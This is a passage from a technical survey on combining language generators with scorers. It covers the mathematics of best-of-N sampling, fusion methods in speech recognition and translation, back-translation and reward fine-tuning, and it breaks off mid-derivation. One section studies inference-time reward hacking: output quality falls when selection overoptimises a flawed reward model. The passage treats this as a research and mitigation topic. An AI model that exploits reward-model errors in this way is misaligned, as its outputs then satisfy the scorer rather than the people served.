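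The effect on the output distribution has a simple form. Let $u$ be a response's rank, meaning the share of the generator's responses that have a lower reward. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All N responses have ranks below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the highest rank has the density $N u^{N-1}$. Best-of-N therefore changes the probability of a response at rank $u$ to

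$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\, N u^{N-1}.$$

The KL divergence from the generator is the average logarithm of the factor $N u^{N-1}$ over the chosen responses. For these, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, P) = \log N + (N-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\Big) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Mudgal and colleagues saw significant overfitting above 10, a level that would take about 60,000 responses to reach.

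The formula is exact if no single response has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound, because some of the N responses will be identical. In the earlier political example, the model gives a neutral response 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten samples is neutral is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The actual divergence is 0.89, well below the bound of 1.40.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling them all doesn't change which response it picks. This gives N a clearer meaning than the weight in ARGS. Best-of-N also can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was under the generator. Token-level steering without a cap on the reward has no such limit.

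### When quality must rise and then fall

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is good. Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at rank $u$. The average quality under best-of-N is

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

Going from one response to two changes quality by $f(2) - f(1) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q, u)$, so quality improves at first if it is positively correlated with reward. As N grows, almost all of the weight moves to the highest ranks, and $f(N)$ approaches $q(1)$, the quality of the responses that the reward model rates highest. If those responses are worse than the generator's average response but the overall correlation is positive, quality must rise and then fall.

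Random errors in the reward are not enough to make quality fall as N grows. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The winner's reward will overstate its quality (economists call this the *winner's curse*), but responses with higher rewards are still better on average, so quality keeps rising with N. Quality falls only if the reward has systematic errors among the highest-scoring responses, such as COMET's failure to detect wrong numbers.

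*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the curve $f(N)$ changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality. The curve would then follow one of four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or steady decline.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a response is good only if its rank is between 40% and 60% or between 99.8% and 99.95%. The chance of choosing a good one is 20% for N = 1, 2% for N = 10, 47% for N = 1,000 and under 1% for N = 10,000, so the curve changes direction more than once. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds if $q(u)$ itself has only one peak or one dip.

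Khalaf and colleagues' main example meets this condition. Quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, with a maximum of 1 at a rank of about 92%. The results are:

| N | Average rank of the chosen response | Average quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 3.62 |

The best N is the one for which the selected response is usually near the peak in quality. Increasing N from 12 to 100 moves the selected response up the scorer's ranking by only seven percentage points but loses most of the improvement in quality.

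#### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, looks for this peak in a sample of responses that have both a reward and a trusted quality score:

1. The program converts each reward to a rank between 0 and 1.
2. It uses the quality scores to estimate $q(u)$.
3. It finds the N at which the slope of $f$ is zero, by solving $\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N \log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$.

The trusted scores can come from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response, because developers need these scores only once, for calibration.

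HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-N. *Soft best-of-N* picks a response with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, so a higher reward makes a response more likely to be picked but doesn't guarantee it. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. If the rewards are ranks, its distribution is almost the same as the tilted distribution, with a KL divergence from the generator at most 0.007 higher for the same average reward. A program can therefore come very close to sampling from the tilted distribution without scoring partial text.

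In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small Pythia model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They reversed the order of the highest rewards, so that the best summaries got the lowest rewards in that group. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once there were around 50 summaries to choose from.

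The second experiment used reward models with natural errors. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the true measure of quality, and much smaller models learned to imitate its choices from 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. In half the setups, 25% of the labels were wrong. The small models then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

In some runs, quality rose and then fell as N grew, especially with wrong labels or little training data. In others it fell from the start, so N = 1 was best, and in a few it stayed flat or fell before rising at large N. In runs with a peak, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached it and then stayed nearly level as N grew. Quality was measured as agreement with a larger reward model, which could share errors with the small ones, so human raters might have found the decline starting earlier.

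A zero slope can also mark the bottom of a dip or the lower of two peaks. A simpler check, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to use the calibration data to estimate $f(N)$ for every N of interest, as the average of $q_i N u_i^{N-1}$ over the scored responses, and pick the N with the highest estimate. The estimate becomes unreliable when N approaches the size of the sample, because only a few responses then have much weight.

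### Coverage

*Coverage* is how likely the generator is to produce good responses. If a good response has a probability of 5%, a list of 77 will almost certainly contain one. If the probability is 0.1%, a list of 1,000 will contain one only 63% of the time.

A longer list improves coverage, but it also gives overrated responses more chances to appear. Suppose that with probability $p$ the generator writes a good response, and with probability $q$ a bad one that the reward model rates above everything else. All other responses are ordinary and get lower rewards. Best-of-N picks a good response if the list contains at least one good response and no overrated ones, which has the probability

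$$(1-q)^N - (1-q-p)^N.$$

With $p$ = 5% and $q$ = 0.1%, the chance of success peaks at 91% for N = 77 and falls to 37% for N = 1,000. If good responses are as rare as overrated ones, at 0.1% each, the best N is about 690 and the chance of success never exceeds 25%. The reward model ranks 99.9% of responses correctly in both cases. How far it can be trusted therefore also depends on the generator, and no choice of N can make up for poor coverage.

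According to Khalaf and colleagues, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and proposes a method based on rejection sampling. Rejection sampling accepts or rejects responses at random instead of always keeping the one with the highest reward.

### Why language-model rescoring may be safer

In Yee and colleagues' results, BLEU did not fall as the candidate list grew. With all three scores, it was still rising between 50 and 100 candidates, from 42.8 to 43.2. These results are only partly comparable with best-of-N because the lists were shorter than those on which reward models failed, and they came from beam search, which collects the translator's most likely outputs instead of random ones.

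Probability scores can be overoptimised too, as Stahlberg's examples of exhaustive search showed. In speech recognition, accuracy also rises and then falls when engineers increase the fusion weight rather than the length of the list of candidates, as in McDermott and colleagues' experiments. But they can use correct transcripts to find the best weight.

Keeping the generator's score in the sum helps protect recognisers from overfitting to the language model. A fluent but wrong transcript may score well under the language model, but it also has to fit the audio. Koch and colleagues tested a denoising language model with and without this check. Their stronger recogniser had an error rate of 4.44% on the harder test recordings. Accepting the language model's corrections outright raised it to 4.57%, while adding the recogniser's score and choosing from the combined list lowered it to 3.70%. The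 longer list and the subtraction of a prior also contributed, so the improvement wasn't due to the recogniser's score alone.

Another reason is that a language model's probabilities must add up to one, so it can't give many texts a high probability. At most 100 can have a probability of 1% or more. There is also a limit on how often it gives normal text too high a probability. If $P^*$ is the true distribution of text and $Q$ is the language model, the average of $Q(y)/P^*(y)$ over texts drawn from $P^*$ is at most 1. Such a text therefore has no more than a 1% chance of getting a probability at least 100 times too high. An ordinary reward model has no such constraint and could give a very high score to any number of responses.

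However, the guarantee covers only text that people would write, and a generator's mistakes may look quite different. A language model can also give higher scores to transcripts that are too short, which is why length bonuses are needed. And because its score doesn't depend on the audio, it would be a poor way to choose a transcript on its own.

Best-of-N could use the first protection by adding the generator's log-probability to the reward, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino do in their calibrated pool. Responses sampled from the generator already reflect its probabilities once, so a total generator weight of $\omega$ requires adding the log-probability with a weight of only $\omega - 1$. Ordinary best-of-N adds nothing, which corresponds to $\omega = 1$. A larger $\omega$ would penalize the rare, overrated responses that long lists bring in, but it would penalize rare good ones equally.

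## Training the generator together with the scorer

Most of the methods so far add a scorer to a finished generator. Training-time integration also lets the scorer, or the text behind it, affect what the generator learns. It takes two forms:

- *The scorer stays attached.* The generator trains with the scorer already in place, and the two models also run together afterwards.
- *The generator absorbs the scorer's knowledge.* The scorer or its text takes part only in training, and afterwards the generator can run alone.

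A generator trained with a scorer attached may do badly without it. If the generator has instead learned the information in the scorer, running it takes no extra computation, but changing that information requires more training.

### Cold fusion

Shallow and deep fusion both start with a recogniser that has already learned an internal language model from its transcripts. *Cold Fusion* (Sriram, Jun and colleagues, 2017) describes two drawbacks of this approach. The recogniser uses part of its capacity to learn which words tend to follow each other, which the external language model has already learned. It also stays biased towards the word patterns in its training transcripts, the problem that prior subtraction addresses.

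Cold fusion therefore trains the recogniser from scratch with a finished, frozen language model attached. At step $j$, let $s_j$ be the recogniser's hidden state and $\ell_j$ the language model's raw scores for every possible next token. The combined system computes

$$h_j = F(\ell_j), \qquad g_j = \sigma\big(W[s_j; h_j] + b\big),$$

$$P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(G([s_j;\; g_j \circ h_j])\big).$$

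Here $F$ and $G$ are small networks, $W$ and $b$ are learned, square brackets join two lists of numbers, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Unlike the gate in deep fusion, $g_j$ depends on the recogniser's state as well as the language model's, so the system can learn to rely more on the language model when the audio is noisy. It also has a separate value for each entry of $h_j$ instead of a single value for all of them. Cold fusion also uses the language model's predictions instead of its hidden state. Two language models with the same vocabulary give predictions in the same format, but their hidden states are unrelated, so this change should make it possible to swap one model for another.

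To test the method across domains, Sriram and colleagues paid people to read out search queries and film transcripts. All the readers got the same instructions, so the two sets of recordings differed mainly in their text. The recognisers trained on about 650 hours of search queries. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| | Search queries | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 14.7 | 43.5 |
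| Deep fusion | 13.9 | 37.5 |
| Deep fusion with the finer gate | 13.6 | 36.7 |
| Cold fusion with the finer gate | 12.1 | 30.0 |
| Cold fusion, complete | 11.9 | 27.5 |
| Recogniser trained on films, alone | – | 17.6 |

Deep fusion closed 23% of the gap between the recogniser trained on queries and the one trained on films, and cold fusion closed 62%. The systems in the third and fourth rows use the same gate, so the 6.7-point difference between them comes from training the recogniser with the language model in place. Sriram and colleagues report that further training on less than a tenth of the film recordings closed almost all of the remaining gap.

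Cold fusion also worked with a much smaller decoder, the part of the recogniser that produces the text. Cutting the decoder from 960 units to 64 raised the ordinary recogniser's error rate on search queries from 14.7% to 34.0%. With cold fusion, the same cut raised the error rate only from 11.5% to 17.4%. This supports the idea that the external model did much of the language modelling in cold fusion.

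However, the experiment had no shallow fusion baseline, so the table can't show whether training with the language model works better than simply adding its score. Cold fusion removed 37% of the errors on films, but shallow fusion removed 38% when Microsoft's attention encoder-decoder moved to the clean LibriSpeech recordings. The language model used in cold fusion had also seen text from both domains before the recogniser's training began, so the experiment didn't test what happens when engineers attach a new language model for a domain they hadn't planned for.

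### Simple fusion

*Simple Fusion* applied the idea to translation without a gate. The translator trains from scratch with a frozen language model, and the program adds the two models' scores at every step. One version, called PreNorm, adds the language model's log-probabilities to the translator's raw scores $S_j$:

$$P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S_j + \log Q_j\big).$$

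Bayes' rule shows what the translator has to learn. The probability of a token given the source sentence $x$ is its probability without the source, multiplied by

$$\frac{P(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_j)}{P(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}.$$

If the language model supplies the next token's probability without the source, the translator's score only has to express the factor by which knowing that token makes the source sentence more likely. In effect, the translator acts as the translation model in the noisy channel.

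The other version, PostNorm, turns the translator's scores into probabilities before combining them:

$$P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(S_j)\, Q_j\big).$$

If the outer step only rescaled the products to add up to one, PostNorm would be identical to PreNorm, because the inner softmax subtracts the same constant from every log-probability. As printed, the formula instead puts the products themselves through softmax, which makes it a different method. The two versions did get different results. The BLEU scores of single systems on the test sets were:

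| | No language model | Shallow fusion | Cold fusion | PreNorm | PostNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Turkish | 11.56 | 11.61 | 11.54 | 11.93 | 12.27 |
| Turkish to English | 16.60 | 16.70 | 16.21 | 16.39 | 17.03 |
| Estonian to English | 16.57 | 16.57 | 15.99 | 17.44 | 17.10 |
| Xhosa to English | 11.49 | 11.65 | 11.29 | 12.13 | 13.27 |

PostNorm beat shallow fusion on all four language pairs, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. On every pair, cold fusion scored below the translator with no language model. For Estonian, shallow fusion made no difference, presumably because the best fusion weight on the development set was zero.

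Training with the language model was also faster. On English to Turkish, PostNorm needed 12 passes through the data to beat the ordinary translator's best score, which took 28. But the resulting translator depended on the language model. Without it, the translator's perplexity on the English-to-Turkish development set was 113.7, compared with 23.5 for an ordinary translator. That was worse even than the language model alone, which had a perplexity of 59.2 without access to the source sentence.

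Baziotis, Haddow and Birch (2020), in *Language Model Prior for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, could not reproduce the benefit. They used a newer network design and 190,000 to 280,000 sentence pairs. In all four translation directions they tested, shallow fusion raised the BLEU score by 0.3 to 0.9 points, while PostNorm lowered it by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

Baziotis and colleagues argue that multiplying probabilities lets the language model block a correct word. Suppose the language model gives a rare name in the source a probability of 0.0001 and a common word 0.1. The translator can still produce the name, but only if it gives the name more than 1,000 times the probability it gives the common word. Baziotis and colleagues did find that PostNorm made the translator's probabilities very sharp. Another possible reason for the conflict with the 2018 results is that they write the formula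 with logarithms, which makes it mathematically the same as PreNorm. They may therefore have tested a different method from the one that did best in 2018.

### Shallow, deep and cold fusion on the same data

Toshniwal, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition*, ran the comparison that was missing from the cold fusion paper. They began with Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone conversations. The language model trained on the same transcripts plus those of a larger collection of calls, about two million utterances in all. They tested the systems on new Switchboard calls and on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family. The word error rates, in percent, were:

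| | Recogniser alone | Shallow fusion | Deep fusion | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 17.1 | 15.6 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| CallHome | 27.9 | 26.6 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| Both | 22.6 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 21.8 |

The simplest method gained almost twice as much as the other two. It was also the easiest to set up, since it needed only a fusion weight (0.2) and a per-token bonus.

They then moved to Google's voice search and dictation, with 22 million training utterances. After the usual beam search, a large language model from Google's production system rescored the eight best transcripts. The table gives the error rate before and after rescoring, followed by the oracle error of the list:

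| | Voice search: before | After | Oracle | Dictation: before | After | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 5.6 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Shallow fusion | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Deep fusion | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Cold fusion | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Before rescoring, shallow and cold fusion tied on voice search, and shallow fusion was better on dictation. Rescoring improved cold fusion on voice search but did not improve shallow fusion.

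The oracle errors explain part of this. Shallow fusion improved the top transcript but made the list as a whole slightly worse. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that it can bring poor transcripts onto the beam when the language model scores them very highly. Cold fusion improved the whole list, so the second language model had better candidates to choose from. The second language model also presumably repeated much of the information shallow fusion had already added.

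Cold fusion improved results on the Google data only when training used very large batches, and a new language model or recogniser may require repeating the training. Toshniwal and colleagues changed the method to use the language model's hidden state, because a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens would have made the original version very large. Preliminary tests on Switchboard suggested that this change improved accuracy, but it removed the ability to swap language models.

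The results are consistent with the large gains in the 2017 paper, which came from a change of domain. In these experiments, the language models and recognisers were trained and tested on much the same kind of speech. CallHome was the closest to a new domain, and shallow fusion was still the best method there.

### Fusion inside the training objective

Cold fusion adds new layers to the recogniser. A more direct option keeps the shallow fusion formula and trains the recogniser to do well under it. If $P$ is the recogniser, $Q$ a frozen language model, and α and β their weights, the training raises the combined probability of the correct transcript $y$:

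$$P_{\mathrm{comb}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, Q(y)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}\, Q(y')^{\beta}}.$$

Engineers call this *maximum mutual information* (MMI) training. It is one of several *discriminative* methods, which raise the score of the correct transcript relative to its competitors. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that MMI changes nothing for an end-to-end recogniser on its own, because the recogniser's probabilities already add up to one. The objective changes only when the formula includes a language model.

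The sum in the denominator covers every possible transcript. Michel, Schlüter and Ney (2020), in *Early Stage LM Integration Using Local and Global Log-Linear Combination*, summed over only a list of the eight best transcripts, and always kept the correct one on the list. They also tried *local fusion*, which needs less computation because it rescales the combined probabilities separately at each token. Local fusion is the same as PreNorm when both weights are 1.

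They trained each recogniser with one language model attached and tested it with that one and with a stronger one. On the harder LibriSpeech test recordings, the word error rates were:

| Training | Original language model (%) | Stronger language model (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, then shallow fusion | 8.4 | 7.8 | 1 |
| Local fusion | 7.6 | 6.9 | 1.06 |
| MMI | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.3 |

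MMI training removed 18% of the errors that remained with standard training and shallow fusion. This is the clearest case in speech recognition of training-time integration beating plain shallow fusion. The benefit also remained when the language model was replaced after training. On the development recordings, a recogniser trained with the weaker language model and then used with the stronger one had an error rate of 6.6%, compared with 6.5% for one trained with the stronger model from the start.

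However, the recogniser trained with local fusion did worse than an ordinary one when both ran without a language model, with an error rate of 12.7% instead of 10.6%. When Michel and colleagues trained both models together, the error rate was 8.3%, worse than the 7.9% from shallow fusion with the original pair. They think the language model lost what it had learned from plain text, because this stage of training used only transcripts.

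Local fusion worked best with a weight of 2 or 3 on the recogniser and about a third of that on the language model. With a weight of 1 on the recogniser and the same ratio, it was slightly worse than ordinary shallow fusion. A higher weight probably helps because the recogniser can then override the language model without extreme probabilities. If so, PreNorm's fixed weight of 1 on both models may partly explain its uneven results.

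#### What the recogniser learns to leave out

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation Between Internal Language Model and Sequence Discriminative Training*, worked out what MMI training does to a recogniser:

1. Let $P_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of transcript $y$ for audio $x$ in the training data. Standard training is at its best when the recogniser's own probabilities equal these.
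2. MMI training is at its best when the *combined* probabilities equal them, so that $P_{\mathrm{comb}}(y \mid x) = P_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)$.
3. The denominator of the combined probability is the same for every transcript of a given recording. Solving for the recogniser therefore gives

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{P_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{Q(y)^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With α = 1, taking logarithms gives

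$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log Q(y) + \text{constant}.$$

So the recogniser learns to subtract the language model's score in advance. Adding the score of a language model for a new domain then gives the same formula as the density ratio method.

In the spaceflight example, the audio fits "launch" and "lunch" equally well. The word is "launch" in 80% of the training transcripts, so standard training leads the recogniser to give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If it is instead trained with a spaceflight language model attached, which already gives those probabilities, the combined output is right only if the recogniser itself gives 0.5 and 0.5. When a restaurant later replaces that model with its own, which gives 0.3 and 0.7, the combined output is the same 0.3 and 0.7, as with prior subtraction.

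The example works because the attached language model has the same bias as the transcripts. With a general model that gave the two words equal probabilities, the recogniser would have kept its bias towards "launch". The recogniser removes only the attached model's bias, which may differ from its own.

Yang and colleagues tested the connection with a transducer on the harder LibriSpeech test recordings. The word error rates, in percent, were:

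| Training | Shallow fusion | With the internal estimate subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| MMI | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 4.3 | 4.2 |

*Minimum Bayes risk* training, in the last row, lowers the expected number of errors instead of raising the probability of the correct transcript. Both kinds of training reduced the error rate by as much as subtraction did, and applying subtraction after training barely reduced it further. When training used a much weaker language model that looked at only one previous token, the error rate was 4.4% for both kinds. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between that model's predictions about text and the recogniser's, which is consistent with the derivation.

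Yang and colleagues estimated the internal language model in the usual way, with the audio silenced, and found that its perplexity, excluding the blank, was 23 both before and after training. This was unexpected, because the estimate should change if training removes the internal language model. To find what had changed, they swapped parts between the two recognisers. Combining the encoder from MMI training with the other parts of the standard recogniser gave an error rate of 4.4%, and the reverse combination gave 4.6%. Most of the benefit was therefore in the encoder, which processes the audio, so an estimate made with the audio silenced can't detect it.

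For in-domain speech, then, the choice between training and subtraction is mainly practical. Subtraction requires no retraining but adds work at decoding time. Training takes a lot of computation once, after which ordinary shallow fusion is enough.

#### Fixing the weights in advance

Attaching the scorer in training can also avoid the need to tune its weight for each kind of speech. Meng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion*, took a transducer trained on 30,000 hours of Microsoft speech and set the weights before a final round of training. In this round, the program lists five transcripts of each recording using fusion and rescales their combined probabilities $\bar{P}$ to add up to one. It then adjusts the recogniser to reduce the expected number of errors:

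$$\sum_{n=1}^{5} \bar{P}(y_n \mid x)\, R(y_n),$$

where $R(y_n)$ is the number of word errors in transcript $y_n$. The recogniser can adapt to the weights, instead of the other way round. All the recognisers in this table trained to reduce expected errors, but only those in the two "fixed in training" rows did so with a language model attached. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| | Average of six test sets | Meetings |
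|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 11.43 | 16.07 |
| Shallow fusion, weight tuned on phone calls | 11.78 | 18.99 |
| Shallow fusion, weight tuned on each test set | 11.00 | 15.97 |
| Shallow fusion, weight fixed in training | 11.07 | 17.54 |
| Subtraction, weights tuned on phone calls | 11.37 | 17.98 |
| Subtraction, weights tuned on each test set | 10.69 | 15.78 |
| Subtraction, weights fixed in training | 10.43 | 15.87 |

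With subtraction, training the generator to fit fixed weights gave a lower average error rate than tuning the weights on the test sets, which isn't possible in practice. With plain shallow fusion, training came close to the average error rate of tuning on the test sets, but meeting transcripts were still less accurate than with no language model.

Unlike in Yang and colleagues' experiments, training with plain fusion did not make subtraction redundant here. One possible reason is that the language model was trained on two billion words of varied text, so its predictions may have differed considerably from the recogniser's. The fixed weight of 0.25 may also have been too high for the meetings, since the best weight for an earlier transducer on a similar set was 0.02.

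The recognisers could also work with a new language model. Meng and colleagues replaced the attached model with one trained on the text of books. With subtraction, the average error rate on LibriSpeech was 7.78%, compared with 9.94% for a recogniser without a language model. They did not report results for the ordinary recogniser with the same language model, so the benefit of the training itself is unclear.

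### Back-translation

In translation, the more successful approach was to drop the external scorer and train the translator on the scorer's training text. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch observed that a neural translator's decoder is already a language model that also sees the source sentence. It should therefore be able to learn directly from text in the target language, if something can stand in for the missing source.

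The first method paired plain text with an empty source sentence, which raised the English-to-German score by only 0.4 or 0.5 BLEU. It also could not use more plain text than real sentence pairs, because the translator began to ignore the source. Back-translation solves this problem by supplying a machine-translated source. The source may contain mistakes, but the target, which the translator learns to produce, is human-written text.

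On the 2014 German-to-English news test, back-translation raised the score by 3.6 points, from 25.9 to 29.5 BLEU. In the 2015 fusion study, shallow and deep fusion gained only 0.1 and 0.4 points. The two studies used different translation models and plain text, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. From English to German, back-translation gained 2.8 points on the 2014 test and 2.9 on the 2015 test.

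The Turkish-to-English experiments help to show where the gain comes from. The averages over four sets of TED talks were:

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 18.4 |
| With English newswire and an empty source | 19.0 |
| With back-translations of the English half of the pairs | 20.1 |
| With back-translated English newswire | 21.1 |

The third row contains no new English text but accounts for 1.7 of the 2.7 points gained. Sennrich and colleagues found that the translator overfitted its small training set, and that adding a second, imperfect version of each source sentence delayed the overfitting. So for small datasets, much of the benefit of back-translation comes from variety in the input, not from knowledge that a language model could have supplied. This may also be why deep fusion gained less than back-translation, at about 1.6 points over its own baseline on the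 same test sets.

Back-translation can adapt a translator to a new domain too. After training on news, an English-to-German system scored 25.5 on TED talks. Further training on back-translated transcripts of talks raised this to 26.7, while real translations of the same transcripts raised it to 28.4.

The quality of the back-translations mattered little. Switching to a reverse translator that was 6 BLEU points better improved the final system by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The amount of text is a bigger limitation. Back-translating 3.6 million German sentences took about a week on one graphics card, while a language model could have trained on all 160 million available sentences. *Simple Fusion* also found that adding more than eight artificial sentence pairs for each real one made translations slightly worse. PostNorm still improved a translator trained with back-translation, so the two methods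 can be combined.

#### A language model as a teacher

Baziotis and colleagues had a different way of absorbing a language model's knowledge. They add a penalty to the translator's training for moving away from the language model's predictions:

$$-\log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\big).$$

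The first term rewards the correct word, and the second encourages the translator to give the other words plausible probabilities. The translator can still disagree with the language model when the source requires it, for instance to copy a name. After training, it runs at its normal speed without the language model. The BLEU scores on the test sets were:

| | German to English | English to German | Turkish to English | English to Turkish |
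|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 26.9 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 11.2 |
| Shallow fusion | 27.8 | 26.0 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Label smoothing | 28.4 | 27.3 | 18.4 | 12.6 |
| Language model as teacher | 30.2 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 13.8 |

*Label smoothing* is a standard trick that uses no language model and gives a little probability to every wrong word during training. It beat shallow fusion in every column, so part of the teacher's advantage over fusion comes from discouraging overconfidence. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which the language model's knowledge adds 1.1 to 1.8 points. Baziotis and colleagues did not test shallow fusion on a translator trained with label smoothing. Training the teacher on ten times as much plain text made little difference, so the translator seems to absorb only some of what a language model has learned.

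### Training recognisers on text

The speech equivalent of back-translation is to have a synthesiser read the text aloud. Good synthetic speech was harder to produce than a rough translation, and in 2018 Toshniwal and colleagues could cite only limited work on it.

Two methods let the recogniser use text without synthetic speech. One alternated between recognising speech and predicting plain text with the audio set to zero, which lowered the error rate on the telephone conversations from 22.6% to 22.3%. The other inserted a trained language model into the recogniser as an extra layer and continued training, which lowered the error rate to 21.8%. The same layer with random starting values gave 22.4%, so most of the improvement came from the language model's earlier training. Both methods had higher error rates than shallow fusion, which gave 21.1%.

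Peyser, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Learning for Large Vocabulary On-Device ASR*, trained a recogniser and a synthesiser together. The synthesiser reads plain text aloud for the recogniser to transcribe, and the recogniser transcribes unlabelled recordings for the synthesiser to read. Both also learn to reconstruct their own inputs. The training used 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech, 60,000 hours of other recordings and 80 million lines of text. The word error rates on the harder test recordings, in percent, were:

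| | Recogniser alone | Shallow fusion | With the internal estimate subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.9 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| With extra text and audio | 20.4 | 16.3 | 16.2 |

Unlike in translation, shallow fusion alone helped more than training on the text, although it also required running a language model with about 100 million parameters. Combining the two methods helped more than either alone. After the extra training, subtracting the internal language model's score improved the result by only 0.1 points instead of 1.2. Peyser and colleagues infer that the training had mainly improved the recogniser's internal language model, so there was less reason to remove it.

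They also tested words that were rare in the transcripts but more common in the extra text. Without a language model, the error rate fell from 16.1% to 15.3%, a smaller improvement than on ordinary recordings, even though one might expect these words to benefit most. Shallow fusion with the standard recogniser gave an error rate of 13.8%.

### Absorbing a reward

Reward-based fine-tuning, the standard way to align a language model, belongs with back-translation. The reward model takes part in training, and afterwards the language model runs without it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as *amortising* the work of steering. A steered model pays for extra computation on every prompt, and fine-tuning pays in advance by changing the generator's weights. Both can aim for the same distribution. There are three common ways to do the fine-tuning:

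- *Reinforcement learning* lets the model write responses and makes high-reward ones more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its ideal result is the tilted distribution.
- *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* samples several responses to each prompt, discards those that fail a check, and trains the model on the rest.
- *Best-of-N distillation* trains the model to imitate the responses that best-of-N would have picked.

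These methods make different mistakes when the model can't match its target exactly. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, reinforcement learning avoids failing responses but may lose some correct solutions. Training on examples that passed the check pushes the model to cover all of them, but it may then also produce responses that fail.

Minimum word error rate training is closely related to the reinforcement learning method. It takes a list of several outputs and makes those with fewer errors than the list's average more likely. The number of errors acts as a negative reward. The important difference is that this reward comes from a correct transcript rather than a learned model of people's preferences.

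### Language models trained with a selector attached

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) is alignment's closest counterpart to cold fusion. The method includes the selection step in the training objective, so training improves the response that a verifier picks from N samples. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes the quality of a single response, even if a program will later choose among many.

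A small example shows why this can lead to a different model. Suppose a maths problem needs method A with a probability of 60% and method B otherwise, and the model can't tell which. If it writes one answer, it should always use A, and it will be right 60% of the time. If a perfect verifier chooses between two answers, a model that uses A with probability $q$ succeeds with probability

$$0.6\,\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) + 0.4\,\big(1 - q^2\big).$$

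The success rate is highest at $q$ = 0.6, where it is 76%. Always using A would still give 60%. But without the verifier, the model with $q$ = 0.6 would be right only 52% of the time. The recognisers that Michel and colleagues trained also did better with their scorer but worse alone.

The derivation by Yang and colleagues suggests a more serious version of this problem for rewards. Suppose a developer trains a language model on example responses while a frozen reward model adds $w\,r(x,y)$ to its score. The same steps then give

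$$P(y \mid x) \propto P_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-w\,r(x,y)}.$$

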